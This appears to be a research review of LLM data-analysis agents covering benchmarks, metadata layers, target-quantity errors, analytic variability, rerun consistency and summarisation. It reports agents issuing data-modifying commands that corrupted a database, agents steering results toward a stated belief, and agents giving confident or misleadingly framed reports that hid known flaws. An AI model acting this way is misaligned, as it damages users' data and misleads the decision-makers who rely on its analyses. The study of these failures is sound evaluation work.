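In the cancer data, an agent identified men by searching the text for MALE. The search also matched FEMALE, so the code recorded women as men, and an analysis restricted to women would miss them. The agent could have avoided this by matching MALE only as a whole word or by checking for FEMALE first.

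In each case the code ran normally, so these are silent errors. The last two both happened because every agent relied on regular expressions (patterns that describe a piece of text) and none tried a date parser or a language model to read the text. Ma and colleagues think this is why every agent failed the patent queries, where dates appear in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The harness was partly responsible because it had no tool for passing rows of text to a language model, and its instructions limited agents to Python's built-in functions and two data libraries.

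### Descriptions and hints

Agents mostly chose the right data on DAB, but on LongDA, the survey benchmark, nearly all the difficulty seemed to be in finding the right information. The benchmarks give agents very different amounts of help. With every query, DAB supplies a description of the tables and columns in each database and what they contain, along with a file of hints, for example that two columns identify the same books despite their different formats. On LongDA, an agent has to find this kind of information in hundreds of thousands of tokens of documentation.

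Even with this help, agents sometimes looked in the wrong place. On a question about English-language books, GPT-5-mini had access to a column with each book's details, including its language. It wrote a query that didn't fetch that column, then searched for "English" in the columns it had fetched.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that users would rarely supply such detailed hints, so the 15% is probably too low for a company with poorly documented databases. *DSABench* (2026), a newer set of 815 tasks, also tests whether agents can choose the right data. On average, an agent has to pick the roughly three databases it needs from 66 candidates.

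### Adding a layer of metadata

If descriptions help, better descriptions might help more. Several companies sell prepared metadata, often called a semantic layer, that records how tables relate and what their columns mean. PromptQL builds one before it answers questions. Hasura's staff compared PromptQL with DAB's ordinary agent, using Claude Opus 4.6 for both and five attempts per query. PromptQL scored 51% and the ordinary agent 44%.

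Hasura sells PromptQL and ran the comparison itself. PromptQL also has its own instructions and way of organising the work, so the metadata alone doesn't account for the seven-point difference. PromptQL did better on seven datasets, with the largest gain, 40 points, on the Yelp reviews, but it did worse on three.

A few answers can also shift the average noticeably, because DAB gives each dataset equal weight however many queries it has. The software packages dataset has only two queries, and each agent made ten attempts at it in total. The ordinary agent got four right and PromptQL none, which narrowed PromptQL's lead by 3.3 points. Four extra correct answers on the sales dataset, which has 13 queries, would have raised an agent's average by only half a point.

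*Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026), a paper from the company permute.ai, reports the 95% result. Its system adds a layer that learns in advance which columns play the same role in different databases, such as "buyer_id" in one and "customer_id" in another. For each question, the system selects the relevant columns and records for the agent, up to a length limit. With Claude Opus 5, the system scored 94.67% on DAB. The company's harness scored 84.13% with the same model but without the learned layer, so the layer added about 10.5 points, or 22 more correct answers in 270 attempts.

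Most of the progress since March therefore came from a newer model and a different harness. The exact share is hard to determine because Torres and Mills give 55.51% for the benchmark's own Opus 4.6 agent, while Ma and colleagues reported 44%, and it isn't clear why the figures differ. The new system must also have solved some of the patent queries, because it scored above 11/12, or 91.7%, the highest score possible without solving any of them.

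The 95% may overstate how reliable the system is. Torres and Mills describe their results as externally validated and say that their rules barred access to the answers, but they haven't released the code. For the public leaderboard, which EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL maintain, teams run their own agents and submit a file of answers with at least five attempts per query. The DAB paper prints the reference answers to its three book queries, so newer models may have seen them in training. The benchmark also has only 54 queries, and a system that answers nearly all of them correctly may still fail on other databases.

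### Definitions and the tools that deliver them

DABstep, an older benchmark, allows a cleaner test of what the metadata contributes. The payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face released it in 2025, with 450 questions about a set of 138,236 payments. The best agent at the time got 14.55% of the hard questions right, and the top system on the leaderboard now gets 89.95%. According to *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026), the leading team reached that score by checking candidate helper functions against the benchmark's correct answers, which the rules don't forbid. Many of the questions also differ only in their names, months or amounts. Ignoring those differences leaves 113 distinct questions, and versions of just 12 of them make up half the benchmark. An agent can therefore answer many DABstep questions with ready-made functions, but these would not help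 with a question that nobody had anticipated.

Most of the hard questions are about fees, and answering them requires knowing that a blank in the table of fee rules means the rule applies to everything. The column names don't reveal this. Suppose a rule has a blank for the card scheme (such as Visa). An agent looking for the fees on a Visa payment will naturally query for rules whose scheme equals Visa. In SQL, a comparison with a blank never counts as true, so the query leaves out the rule and the agent misses a fee that applies.

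Ye tested four ways of giving agents this knowledge. Some agents saw only the tables. Others also had the benchmark's manual, pasted whole into their instructions. A third group could look up definitions one at a time, and a fourth had the same lookup tools with all the definitions blanked out. These are the shares of hard questions answered correctly:

| Model | Tables only | Manual in the instructions | Lookup tools, blank | Lookup tools, with definitions |
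|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 13.9% | 22.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 22.6% | 42.9% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 50.3% | 51.2% | 77.4% |

Filling in the definitions raised accuracy by 26 to 36 points, much more than the empty tools did. How the agent received the knowledge also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 did no better with the whole manual in its instructions than without it; the two scores differed by three questions out of 332. Ye looked at the code and found that agents with the manual wrote out every condition of the fee rule in 3% to 9% of the tasks that needed it. Agents that could look up the rule wrote out every condition in 39% to 98% of those tasks. An organisation that pastes its codebook into an agent's instructions may gain little accuracy.

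Ye had to reconstruct most of the answer key from published submissions, and this key slightly inflated the scores. The gap remained when DABstep's own system marked two sets of GLM's answers, which scored 51.9% with definitions to look up and 18.8% with the pasted manual. A more serious limit is that the definitions helped only with the topics they covered. On the few hard questions that weren't about fees, they gave no detectable advantage over the pasted manual, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best with the tables alone.

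Agents can still make errors when they have good definitions. When GPT-5.6 Sol could look up definitions, it correctly answered 94.9% of the questions that followed directly from the fee rules, but only 56.1% of those that added a further step, such as a what-if scenario or a search for the cheapest option.

The experiment also showed that agents can damage the data they are analyzing. Agents without the governed lookup tools sent 166 commands that would have changed the data, and they corrupted the database twice. Agents whose tools did not allow such commands never tried one. DAB's harness avoids the problem by giving agents read-only access.

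Adding a metadata layer doesn't always improve scores. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), it lowered the first of several reported scores by 1.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and raised it by 0.8 points for GPT-6 Astra, whose runs also took about 27 minutes longer. The tasks differ from Ye's, so the results don't contradict each other, but an organisation has good reason to test a layer on its own questions before paying for it.

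### A folder of mixed files

Analysts work with more than databases. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that gives agents a question and a folder with a median of 20 files, most of them irrelevant to the question. The files can be spreadsheets, databases, long documents or videos, in English or Chinese. One task asks which investment funds beat their benchmark and also triggered an alert. The alert rule is in a video, the funds' benchmarks are in a PDF and the daily fund values are in a database.

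The researchers made the 410 tasks by converting existing database questions, mostly about finance. They used a language model to turn some of the tables into documents, and they turned some of the results into videos. Two reviewers then solved each task without seeing the answer, and the team repaired or dropped any task the reviewers couldn't agree on. The documents are still artificial, so they may be tidier than a real company's.

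An agent has to return a complete table, and one missing or extra row or column makes the table wrong. With the same harness for every model, Grok 4.5 got 66.34% of the tables right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 64.63%, a difference of seven tasks. Kimi K3 got 53.41%, and three other models got between 28% and 40%. Every model scored lower on tasks that required a join, by 9.7 to 19.8 percentage points, and on tasks with evidence in more than one format, by 1.8 to 14.0 points. These tasks may also differ in other ways, so joins and formats may not explain the full gaps.

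The researchers then kept one model, MiMo-V2.5, and changed the harness:

| Harness | Correct tables |
|---|---|
| Grok Build | 46.34% |
| Claude Code | 44.63% |
| DataSpace-Agent | 39.27% |
| Codex | 34.88% |
| Smolagents | 30.98% |

The choice of harness made a difference of 15.36 points. The harnesses may rank differently with other models. Codex, for example, is OpenAI's harness but was tested with another company's model, so its result doesn't show how well it works with OpenAI's models.

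Li, Luo and colleagues also traced 136 of Grok 4.5's failures. In 60 of them, the agent had the result it needed but added or left out a column when writing the final table. Counting all 60 as correct would raise Grok 4.5's accuracy to 81%. That figure is too generous because a missing column can matter, though an extra one rarely misleads anyone. DataSpace penalizes extra material and DAB ignores it, so their scores aren't comparable.

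DataSpace gives no hints about where to look, yet only three of the 136 failures came from choosing the wrong source. DAB's descriptions and hints therefore can't be the only reason that agents found the right data there. The amount of material probably matters too, since an agent can open all 20 files in a folder but can't read hundreds of thousands of tokens of codebooks with the same care. Another 21 failures came from agents that found the right file but extracted values wrongly or misunderstood what they meant.

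### The designs of the winning systems

DataSpace was the test for the KDD Cup 2026, a public competition. The organisers then examined the code of the ten best entries and described what they had in common in *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026). All ten turned material from documents and videos into structured evidence, such as tables, before computing with it. Nine limited how many times the agent could try to repair its work, seven checked the extracted material for errors or gaps, and seven recorded which source or tool each piece of evidence came from.

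The study can't show which of these features work, because it gives no accuracy figures, doesn't describe the losing entries and doesn't test what happens when a feature is removed. If the losing teams also turned documents into tables, doing so can't explain why the others won. Only three of the ten systems wrote down what the final table should contain, and the winner wasn't one of them, even though wrong columns were the main problem in Grok 4.5's failures. The winner may have dealt with the problem in another way, or lost points there and made them up elsewhere.

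The study suggests that voting may not catch a mistake that every attempt shares. The winning system chose which tables to use in five rounds of votes. The researchers checked its choices on 33 tasks against lists of needed tables taken from programs written by a model. The system missed a listed table in five tasks, and in two of those the missing table got no votes in any round. The runner-up aimed for four matching answers before stopping, but its attempts all used the same tables extracted from the documents, so all four could have shared a misread figure.

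## Do agents calculate the right quantity by a sound method?

An agent can find the right data, read it correctly and write code that works as intended, and still answer a different question from the one the decision depends on. It can also answer the right question with a method that doesn't suit the data. Many of the wrong answers in the Data Agent Benchmark seemed to come from errors of these two kinds. Such errors are harder to find than a misread table, because a reviewer who checks every figure against its source and reruns the code will get the same wrong result.

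### One question with two answers

Suppose a child protection agency runs a hotline for reporting concerns about children. After each call, a worker decides whether to investigate, and an investigation can lead to help such as counselling and home visits. The agency asks an LLM agent how likely these children are to be reported again within six months.

The agent could count how many children in the records came back. It could also estimate how many would come back if the agency didn't investigate. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, give estimates of both from a real hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The recorded rate is 25%, but the rate without an investigation would be 30%. The agency investigated about half of the children, and investigation lowers the rate to about 20%, so the recorded rate is a mixture:

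recorded rate = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 25%

Both readings are defensible, but they suit different decisions. An agency planning next year's hotline staff needs the 25%, provided it keeps investigating half of the children. An agency deciding whom to investigate needs the 30%, because it wants to know what would happen if it did nothing. If its rule were to investigate whenever the risk is above 28%, it would investigate these children if the agent returned 30% but not if it returned 25%. The definition of a target quantity therefore also has to include what action people take.

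### How past decisions hide risk

The wrong target can also reverse a ranking. Take two invented groups of children, one that the agency nearly always investigated and one that it rarely did:

| | Share investigated | Come back if investigated | Come back if not investigated | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 29% |

The records make group B look riskier, although group A would be in much more danger without an investigation. An agency that ranked children by recorded outcomes would stop investigating the children it had helped most. Testing the predictions on old records wouldn't reveal the problem, because past investigations lowered the rates in those records too. Zhang and Coston call this problem decision dependency.

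One remedy is to train the prediction model only on children the agency didn't investigate. Let X be what the records contain about a child, T be 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it didn't, and Y be the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have without an investigation. Then

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The left side is the target, the expected outcome without an investigation for children with characteristics X. The right side is the average recorded outcome among similar children whom the agency didn't investigate. In the example, this average is 50% for group A and 30% for group B, which puts the groups in the correct order.

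The two sides are equal only if, among children with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to investigate is unrelated to how the child would have fared without an investigation. If a worker investigates because a child sounds frightened on the phone, and nobody records this, the uninvestigated children are the safer ones and the formula understates the risk. The records must also include some uninvestigated children with each combination of recorded characteristics.

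### Predictions without guidance

Zhang and Coston tested whether models notice this problem. They used the child welfare task and two others with the same structure: predicting healthcare costs for patients, some of whom had joined a care programme, and predicting earnings for jobseekers, some of whom had received training. In all three, the right target was the outcome without the help. Each request described the data, showed ten rows and asked for Python code. The models replied once and had no tools, so the study tests how models choose a target rather than how a complete agent works.

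The researchers sent each request 30 times to each of 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't run the code, but had a language model judge whether its procedure fitted the target. In a check on the newer models, the judge agreed with one of the researchers on 104 of 105 responses. These are the shares of responses with suitable code when the request gave no guidance on the target or method:

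| Task | Six older models, August 2026 | Five newer models, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

The employment data are well known in research on cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models were trained on that research. The models also differed a lot. On child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

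GPT-6 Astra did recognise the problem in 28 of those 30 explanations. Among the newer models, 57% of the child welfare responses mentioned that investigations affect the outcome but included code that didn't account for this. Nearly three-quarters of these warned that the predictions didn't show what the risk would be without an investigation. The warning helps someone who reads the explanation, but not a caseworker who sees only the risk scores.

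The wording of the request is part of the problem. It specified a model of the recorded outcome, so a response that predicted that outcome and explained this followed the instructions. But the request also mentioned that the predictions would inform screening decisions, which should have prompted a careful analyst to ask whether the recorded outcome was the right one to predict. In the healthcare case, the error may be smaller than the result suggests, because only about 0.9% of the patients had joined the programme, so for most kinds of patient the recorded costs would be close to the costs without it. The study scored the procedure, not the size of the resulting error.

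### Standard methods and broken assumptions

Models do better when the task leaves them fewer choices. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), from the US policy research company Mathematica, tested models on 35 questions about American Community Survey data. Some were descriptive questions, which asked for population estimates, and others were causal questions, which asked for the effect of one thing on another. A company article with the same title (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) reports that models that could run code got 75% to 92% of the descriptive questions right. The models differed even more on the causal questions. Without access to the data or code, they often made errors large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion.

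ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right but not every population estimate, which is surprising because causal questions are usually harder. One possible reason is that a causal question can have an agreed answer only if there is little doubt about the method, so it mainly tests whether a model can carry the method out. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the model would choose a suitable method for an open question. Poorly labelled variables lowered accuracy across the models.

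Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* comes closer to everyday work. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, turned its own past projects into tests for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent correctly combined messy administrative spreadsheets into one dataset in every run. It also built a model to sort cases into categories, and beat Nesta's human benchmark every time. In both tasks, the agent could check its work against a clear definition of success.

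Nesta then gave the agent spreadsheets in which the reporting method changed partway through the series. Such a change can create a false trend. For example, if a council counts the people who use a service until 2019, then counts households from 2020, the numbers will fall sharply even if nobody stops using it. Nesta told the agent to deal with any changes in reporting and methodology, but every run returned what Nesta calls a "clean, confident, wrong dataset", with figures that were not comparable across the series.

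The agent also missed broken assumptions in a difference-in-differences analysis. This method estimates the effect of a programme by comparing a place that had it with a place that didn't:

effect = (after − before, with the programme) − (after − before, without it)

If unemployment falls from 10% to 7% in a town with a job programme and from 10% to 9% in a town without one, the programme's estimated effect is −2 percentage points. This estimate assumes that unemployment would have fallen equally in both towns without the programme. If the first town was already recovering faster, the programme may have done nothing, even though the subtraction is correct.

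Nesta's analysts had concluded that core assumptions of their model didn't hold. The agent never reached that conclusion, even in runs where its model and estimates were nearly identical to theirs. In some runs it raised concerns, but in most it presented the results as reassuring or inconclusive. The agent's modelling choices also changed the main estimate by up to 100%.

In another test, the agent had to estimate how features of a survey affected the responses, and the quantity it estimated depended on the programming language. It reported effects for individuals when Nesta asked for R and effects for the population as a whole when Nesta asked for Python. Nesta considers both acceptable, but thinks the agent followed the most popular software in each language, not the research question. A manager who asked for Python because the office uses it would have unknowingly chosen population effects.

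Nesta first ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no difference when it repeated them with Claude Fable 5. Nesta doesn't give the number of runs, so a rate of "around 20%" is only approximate. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why the agents succeeded in every run on the ordinary spreadsheets but in none on the ones with a change.

### Many agents, one dataset

Some questions can be answered by several sound methods, with no single right one. This is why human research teams often reach different conclusions from the same data, and agents make it easy to see how much the conclusions can vary.

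Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One was about how fast trading volume was growing. The middle half of the agents' estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year, and a single choice explained 95% of the variation. Some agents had counted shares and others had counted dollars. Roughly,

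growth in dollar volume = growth in share volume + growth in the share price

so when the price rises, the two measures give different answers and both are correct. Among agents that chose the same measure, the middle half of the estimates covered at most 0.25 points. One question to the person who asked would have settled nearly all of the disagreement. Other hypotheses were less tidy. For one measure of trading costs, the most important choice explained only 14% of the variation.

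Having the agents review one another's work barely narrowed the spread. Showing them the five top-rated reports narrowed it a lot, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. Agreement among agents that have read each other's reports is therefore weak evidence that their method is right.

Fixing the target quantity in advance doesn't remove the spread in results either. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets and told them exactly what to estimate. One hypothesis was that people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Even among the analyses that passed an AI audit, some found a closer fit among heavier viewers and others found a looser one. The agents had chosen different control variables, types of regression and ways of combining survey years.

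The researchers also varied the instructions to test whether this would change the conclusions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false and told others to find the analysis that supported it most. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher in the second group, depending on the dataset. The second instruction is extreme because it openly demands a favourable result. The AI audit rejected 57% of the runs with that instruction, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions, but excluding the rejected runs reduced the effect without eliminating it. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

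A stated belief had a larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). In that study, 160 agents worked on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent was told to analyze the data rigorously and was given a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the question. The agent then tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

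On immigration, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions. Their estimates of how much welfare support changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points among human teams with opposing views on immigration. A gap of 0.8 points remained when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real link to welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs also diverged when the researchers specified in advance which quantity to estimate.

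The two studies seem to differ on how much an agent's beliefs affect its results, possibly because the agents searched for different lengths of time. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they picked a result to report. If search length does explain the difference, a manager who tells an agent that a programme "seems to be working" does more harm in a long, open-ended analysis than in a short one.

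The reports gave little sign of this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and most of the human experts who looked at a sample of 40 found none in 31. Miao and colleagues therefore propose judging a result by its place among all the results that reasonable analyses could have produced. Their m-value is

m = probability that a reasonable analysis gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one

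They estimate it by having agents produce many analyses of the same data. For the human teams' work on immigration, 13.5% of the results had an m-value below 5%. Only about 5% would have if the teams had picked reasonable analyses at random, so some teams may have selected their results. But Gao and Xiao found that agents try a narrower range of methods than people do, so an ordinary human analysis can look extreme compared with the agents' analyses.

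### Whether a fuller request helps

There is good evidence that the agents lacked instructions and that a complete request would prevent most of these errors. When Zhang and Coston's request stated the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of the responses had suitable code. Nesta's agent handled the change in reporting in every run once the prompt spelled out how the definition had changed. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team that had studied football referees, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

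In each of these cases, though, the person who wrote the request had already solved the hard part. When Nesta's prompt gave the year of the change but didn't say what had changed, only about 20% of runs succeeded. If an organisation has forgotten that it changed a definition, it can't tell the agent about the change.

Zhang and Coston's plainest form of guidance, which contained no statistics, also had to come from someone who had already noticed the problem. It mentioned that an investigation might protect a child and that the model could use past screening decisions in training. With this guidance, the newer models wrote suitable code in over 99% of responses, and the older ones in 51% to 57%, depending on the task. But when the older models were given such descriptions, the share of their responses that misleadingly claimed to estimate the target rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, mostly because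 the models repeated the target in their explanations without changing their code. The newer models almost never did this.

Prescribing the method can also lead models to leave its assumptions unstated. Among the newer models' child welfare responses that used a relevant method, 96% named an assumption behind it when the request described the situation in plain language, but only 36% did when the request told the models to train on the uninvestigated children. The code was right in both cases, but an agency that gave the direct instruction would usually not be reminded to ask whether workers had acted on something missing from the records.

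An agent could instead ask for what it needs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, using a real project at a large company that wanted a system to turn ordinary questions into database queries. They listed 17 of the customer's requirements, including how accurate and fast the system had to be. A language model played the customer. It opened with a vague request that left out 14 to 17 of these requirements and answered the agent's questions. The agent then wrote down the requirements.

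Across 15 models, the agents' final documents correctly included 60.0% of the withheld facts. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 81.7%, while the open-weight models, which anyone can download, recovered 42% to 49%. Asking more questions didn't always help, since Claude Opus 5 asked for clarification 9.0 times per conversation and did only about as well as Opus 5.5, which asked 5.5 times.

A more detailed opening request didn't consistently help either. Of the 14 facts that the customer always withheld at first, the Claude models obtained 71.4% after the vaguest opening but only 53.6% after the most detailed one. The other models stayed near 30%. Agents may be less likely to ask about missing facts when a request looks complete, which would make a half-finished specification riskier than an obviously vague one.

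These results come from a single project with a simulated customer, and the task was to build a system rather than answer an analytical query. The scoring was also rough. The language model's judgments matched those of human checkers 70.6% of the time on whether the agent had recovered a fact, and 82.4% of the time on whether the customer had disclosed it.

The agents left 874 (21.2%) of the 4,122 facts that the customer disclosed to them out of the final document. These omissions make up nearly a third of all the facts that the agents failed to recover. In one run, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the withheld facts but left out the limits on response time, which were crucial to the project. Liu and colleagues recommend that a person review the requirements before the work goes ahead. The customer is well placed to do this because they already gave the answers that the agents left out.

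## Do agents give the same answer twice, and do they signal their errors?

Even when an organisation has defined its question exactly, an agent can give a different number each time it is asked. The answer can change because someone runs the same request again, rewords it without changing its meaning, or alters an intermediate step, such as a summary that the agent reads in place of a document. Testing a new wording or summary also means running the agent again, so an analyst has to know how often the answer changes when the identical request is repeated before attributing a change to the wording or the summary.

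### Rerunning the same request

In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents vary in exploratory analysis, the search for patterns in data before testing a particular hypothesis. They simulated a supply chain in which goods pass from producers through a wholesaler to shops and customers. Some producers deliver poor batches of certain goods, but no column in the data records quality. The agent has to work out from delivery, order and sales records which combinations of producer and product caused lost sales.

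The researchers tested 15 configurations of models from eight families, most of them at both a low and a high reasoning setting. Each configuration ran five times in each of four conditions, which makes 300 runs, all in the same harness. They scored each list of suspects by its overlap with the true list:

score = correct combinations named / combinations on either list

If four combinations are at fault and the agent names three of them and one innocent one, it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

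The average score was only 0.36. The table shows the spread of scores for some of the configurations, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average).

| Model and reasoning setting | Average score | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 |
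| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.10 | 2.00 |

A coefficient of 2.00 is the maximum for five runs and occurs only if four of them score zero. So in every condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low setting found something in one run and nothing in the other four. The data contained the answer, since some configurations got perfect scores. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 score higher and vary less, but had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five runs per condition are too few to measure spread precisely, and the study covers a single simulated business problem. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher.

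Łabędzki and colleagues argue that an unstable agent is worth less than its average suggests, because people have to check more of its work. They express this as a discount:

business utility = average score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

where CV is the coefficient of variation. By this formula, an agent that averages 0.5 with a CV of 0.5 is worth only 0.15. Across all configurations, the average falls from 0.36 to 0.15. But the two constants come from psychological research on how people weigh losses, and nobody in the study timed a reviewer. The formula also applies no discount to an agent that scores 0.5 in every run, although every one of its answers needs correcting.

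If an analyst takes two hours to check each answer and reruns the agent whenever the check fails, the average checking time for one correct answer is 2/p hours, where p is the probability that a run is right and runs are independent. That is 2.2 hours for an agent that is right 90% of the time and 5 hours for one that is right 40% of the time. The second agent would waste time if the analyst could do the work by hand in four hours. If an agent makes the same mistake in every run, rerunning it never produces a correct answer.

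Agents are similarly inconsistent in other kinds of work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, researchers at Princeton ran 15 models five times on each task from two benchmarks, one for general research with web pages and files and the other for airline customer service. They measured consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. This gives 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for every model, and newer models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

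This measure records only success or failure, so it can understate how much an agent's answers vary. An agent that returned five different wrong percentages would count as perfectly consistent.

The Princeton team turned off models' deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it, but results still varied. Even without that randomness, tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the provider's servers are, can change one word in a model's output and thereby change the rest of the analysis.

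### Rewording the request

The Princeton team also had a language model rewrite each task five times, keeping the content but adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. They measured sensitivity to wording by dividing accuracy on the new versions by accuracy on the original. Sensitivity differed a lot between models, and the latest ones were only modestly better. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data, so their trouble with casual phrasing is odd.

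Łabędzki and colleagues found no such effect overall when they replaced their short prompt with an unambiguous one. The average score was 0.41 with the short prompt and 0.39 with the clearer one, a difference well within the variation between runs. Three of the 15 configurations seemed to respond to the change, but with five runs each and no correction for multiple comparisons, at least one of those results could easily be due to chance. Weakening the signal in the data had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 0.23.

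These rewordings don't change the question. A phrase that alters what the agent tries to estimate, such as Nesta's request for Python instead of R, can change the answer much more.

### Replacing a document with a summary

Long documents cost money to process, so many systems have one model summarise a document and another act on the summary. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested whether summarising changes the decision. They collected 300 management discussions of results from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from S&P 100 companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length.

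Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then read either the full text or the summary. It gave the probabilities that the text pointed to the share losing more than 5% in the next quarter, gaining more than 5%, or ending up in between. These outcomes roughly correspond to sell, buy and hold, although the prompt told the model not to give a full investment recommendation and to ignore the share price. The researchers averaged the probabilities from three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the decision. The table shows how often the decision based on the summary differed from the one based on the full text.

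| What the model read | Filings | Investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| A plain summary | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary written to keep context | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| The better supported of two such summaries | 20.3% | 18.5% |

The first row is the baseline for how often decisions change when the model rereads the same document. With a plain summary of a filing, 33 decisions in 100 changed, but about 11 would be expected to change if the model reread the filing. That leaves about 22 in 100 attributable to the summary. The same subtraction leaves about 15 for the investor calls. These figures are approximate because the decision on a borderline document might change for either reason.

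The right baseline also depends on how many times an organisation runs the model on each document. Two single readings of the same filing disagreed 16.3% of the time, and averaging three readings lowered the figure to 11.0%. An organisation that runs the model once per document should therefore expect more noise than the table shows.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5 making the decisions. Averaged over both models, the baseline rates were 7.0% for filings and 5.7% for calls, and plain summaries raised them to 31.5% and 24.9%. So the effect isn't limited to Gemini, but both models, like GPT-5.4-mini, are lightweight and built for speed and low cost. The study didn't test a stronger model, which might write better summaries and reread documents more consistently.

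The summaries were mostly true but left out the facts needed to interpret them. Comparisons, caveats and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. On one investor call, Lockheed Martin's management described the Golden Dome missile-defence programme as an opportunity they could not yet quantify. Gemini was neutral when given the full transcript, or a summary that kept this qualification and a warning about older programmes. It became bullish when given a summary that left out the warning and listed Golden Dome as a main source of new growth.

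Where summarizing a filing had changed the decision, the researchers added the missing context to the summary, and the original decision returned in 37% of cases. Adding background or random facts from the same filing restored it in only 16% to 19%. Missing context therefore explains some of the changes, but most of the changed decisions must have had other causes as well. Longer summaries of up to 40 points didn't bring the rate of changed decisions near the baseline.

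Asking for context cut the rate for filings by about a third but made no clear difference for calls. Having an agent write two summaries, check their disagreements against the source and choose one worked better for calls than the plain summary, but it wasn't clearly better than asking for context. Summaries of the same document by two different models also led to different decisions about a quarter of the time.

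A changed decision isn't necessarily worse, because the model may have misjudged the full text. Liu and Liu (2026) give a reason to suspect this in *Reading Is Not Using*, where they surrounded the same information about a company with 2,000 to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. As the text grew, a risk the company had disclosed no longer had a detectable influence on the model's investment judgment, although the model could still find the disclosure when asked directly. Restating the risk in a structured form next to the decision restored its influence. Splitting the text into chunks and summarising each one tended to lose the information altogether.

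Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that plain summaries can be worse than the full text. In a commercial product that forecasts share returns, forecasts from plain summaries correlated with actual returns about an eighth less than forecasts from the full text. When an agent had checked the summaries against the source, the correlation was 8.3% higher than with the full text. The paper gives no absolute figures for the product, so these could be large percentage changes in a very weak correlation.

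### What agreement between runs can show

Whether to trust a number that five runs agree on depends on why the agent makes mistakes. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and the health department asks it each question five times and takes the most common answer.

If each run goes wrong independently and every mistake produces a different number, two correct runs are enough to win the vote. The vote then fails only if none or one of the five runs is right:

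1 − 0.4⁵ − 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.91

If the runs still go wrong independently but every mistake leads to the same wrong number, the right answer wins only if at least three of the five runs find it, and the chance of that falls to 68%. If the codebook is instead clear for 60% of the questions and misleading for the rest, and every run reads it the same way, the five runs are either all right or all wrong on each question, and voting leaves accuracy at 60%.

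| How mistakes arise | Majority vote is right | Answer is right when all five runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with different wrong numbers | 91% | 100% |
| Independently, with the same wrong number | 68% | 88% |
| From a misreading shared by every run | 60% | 60% |

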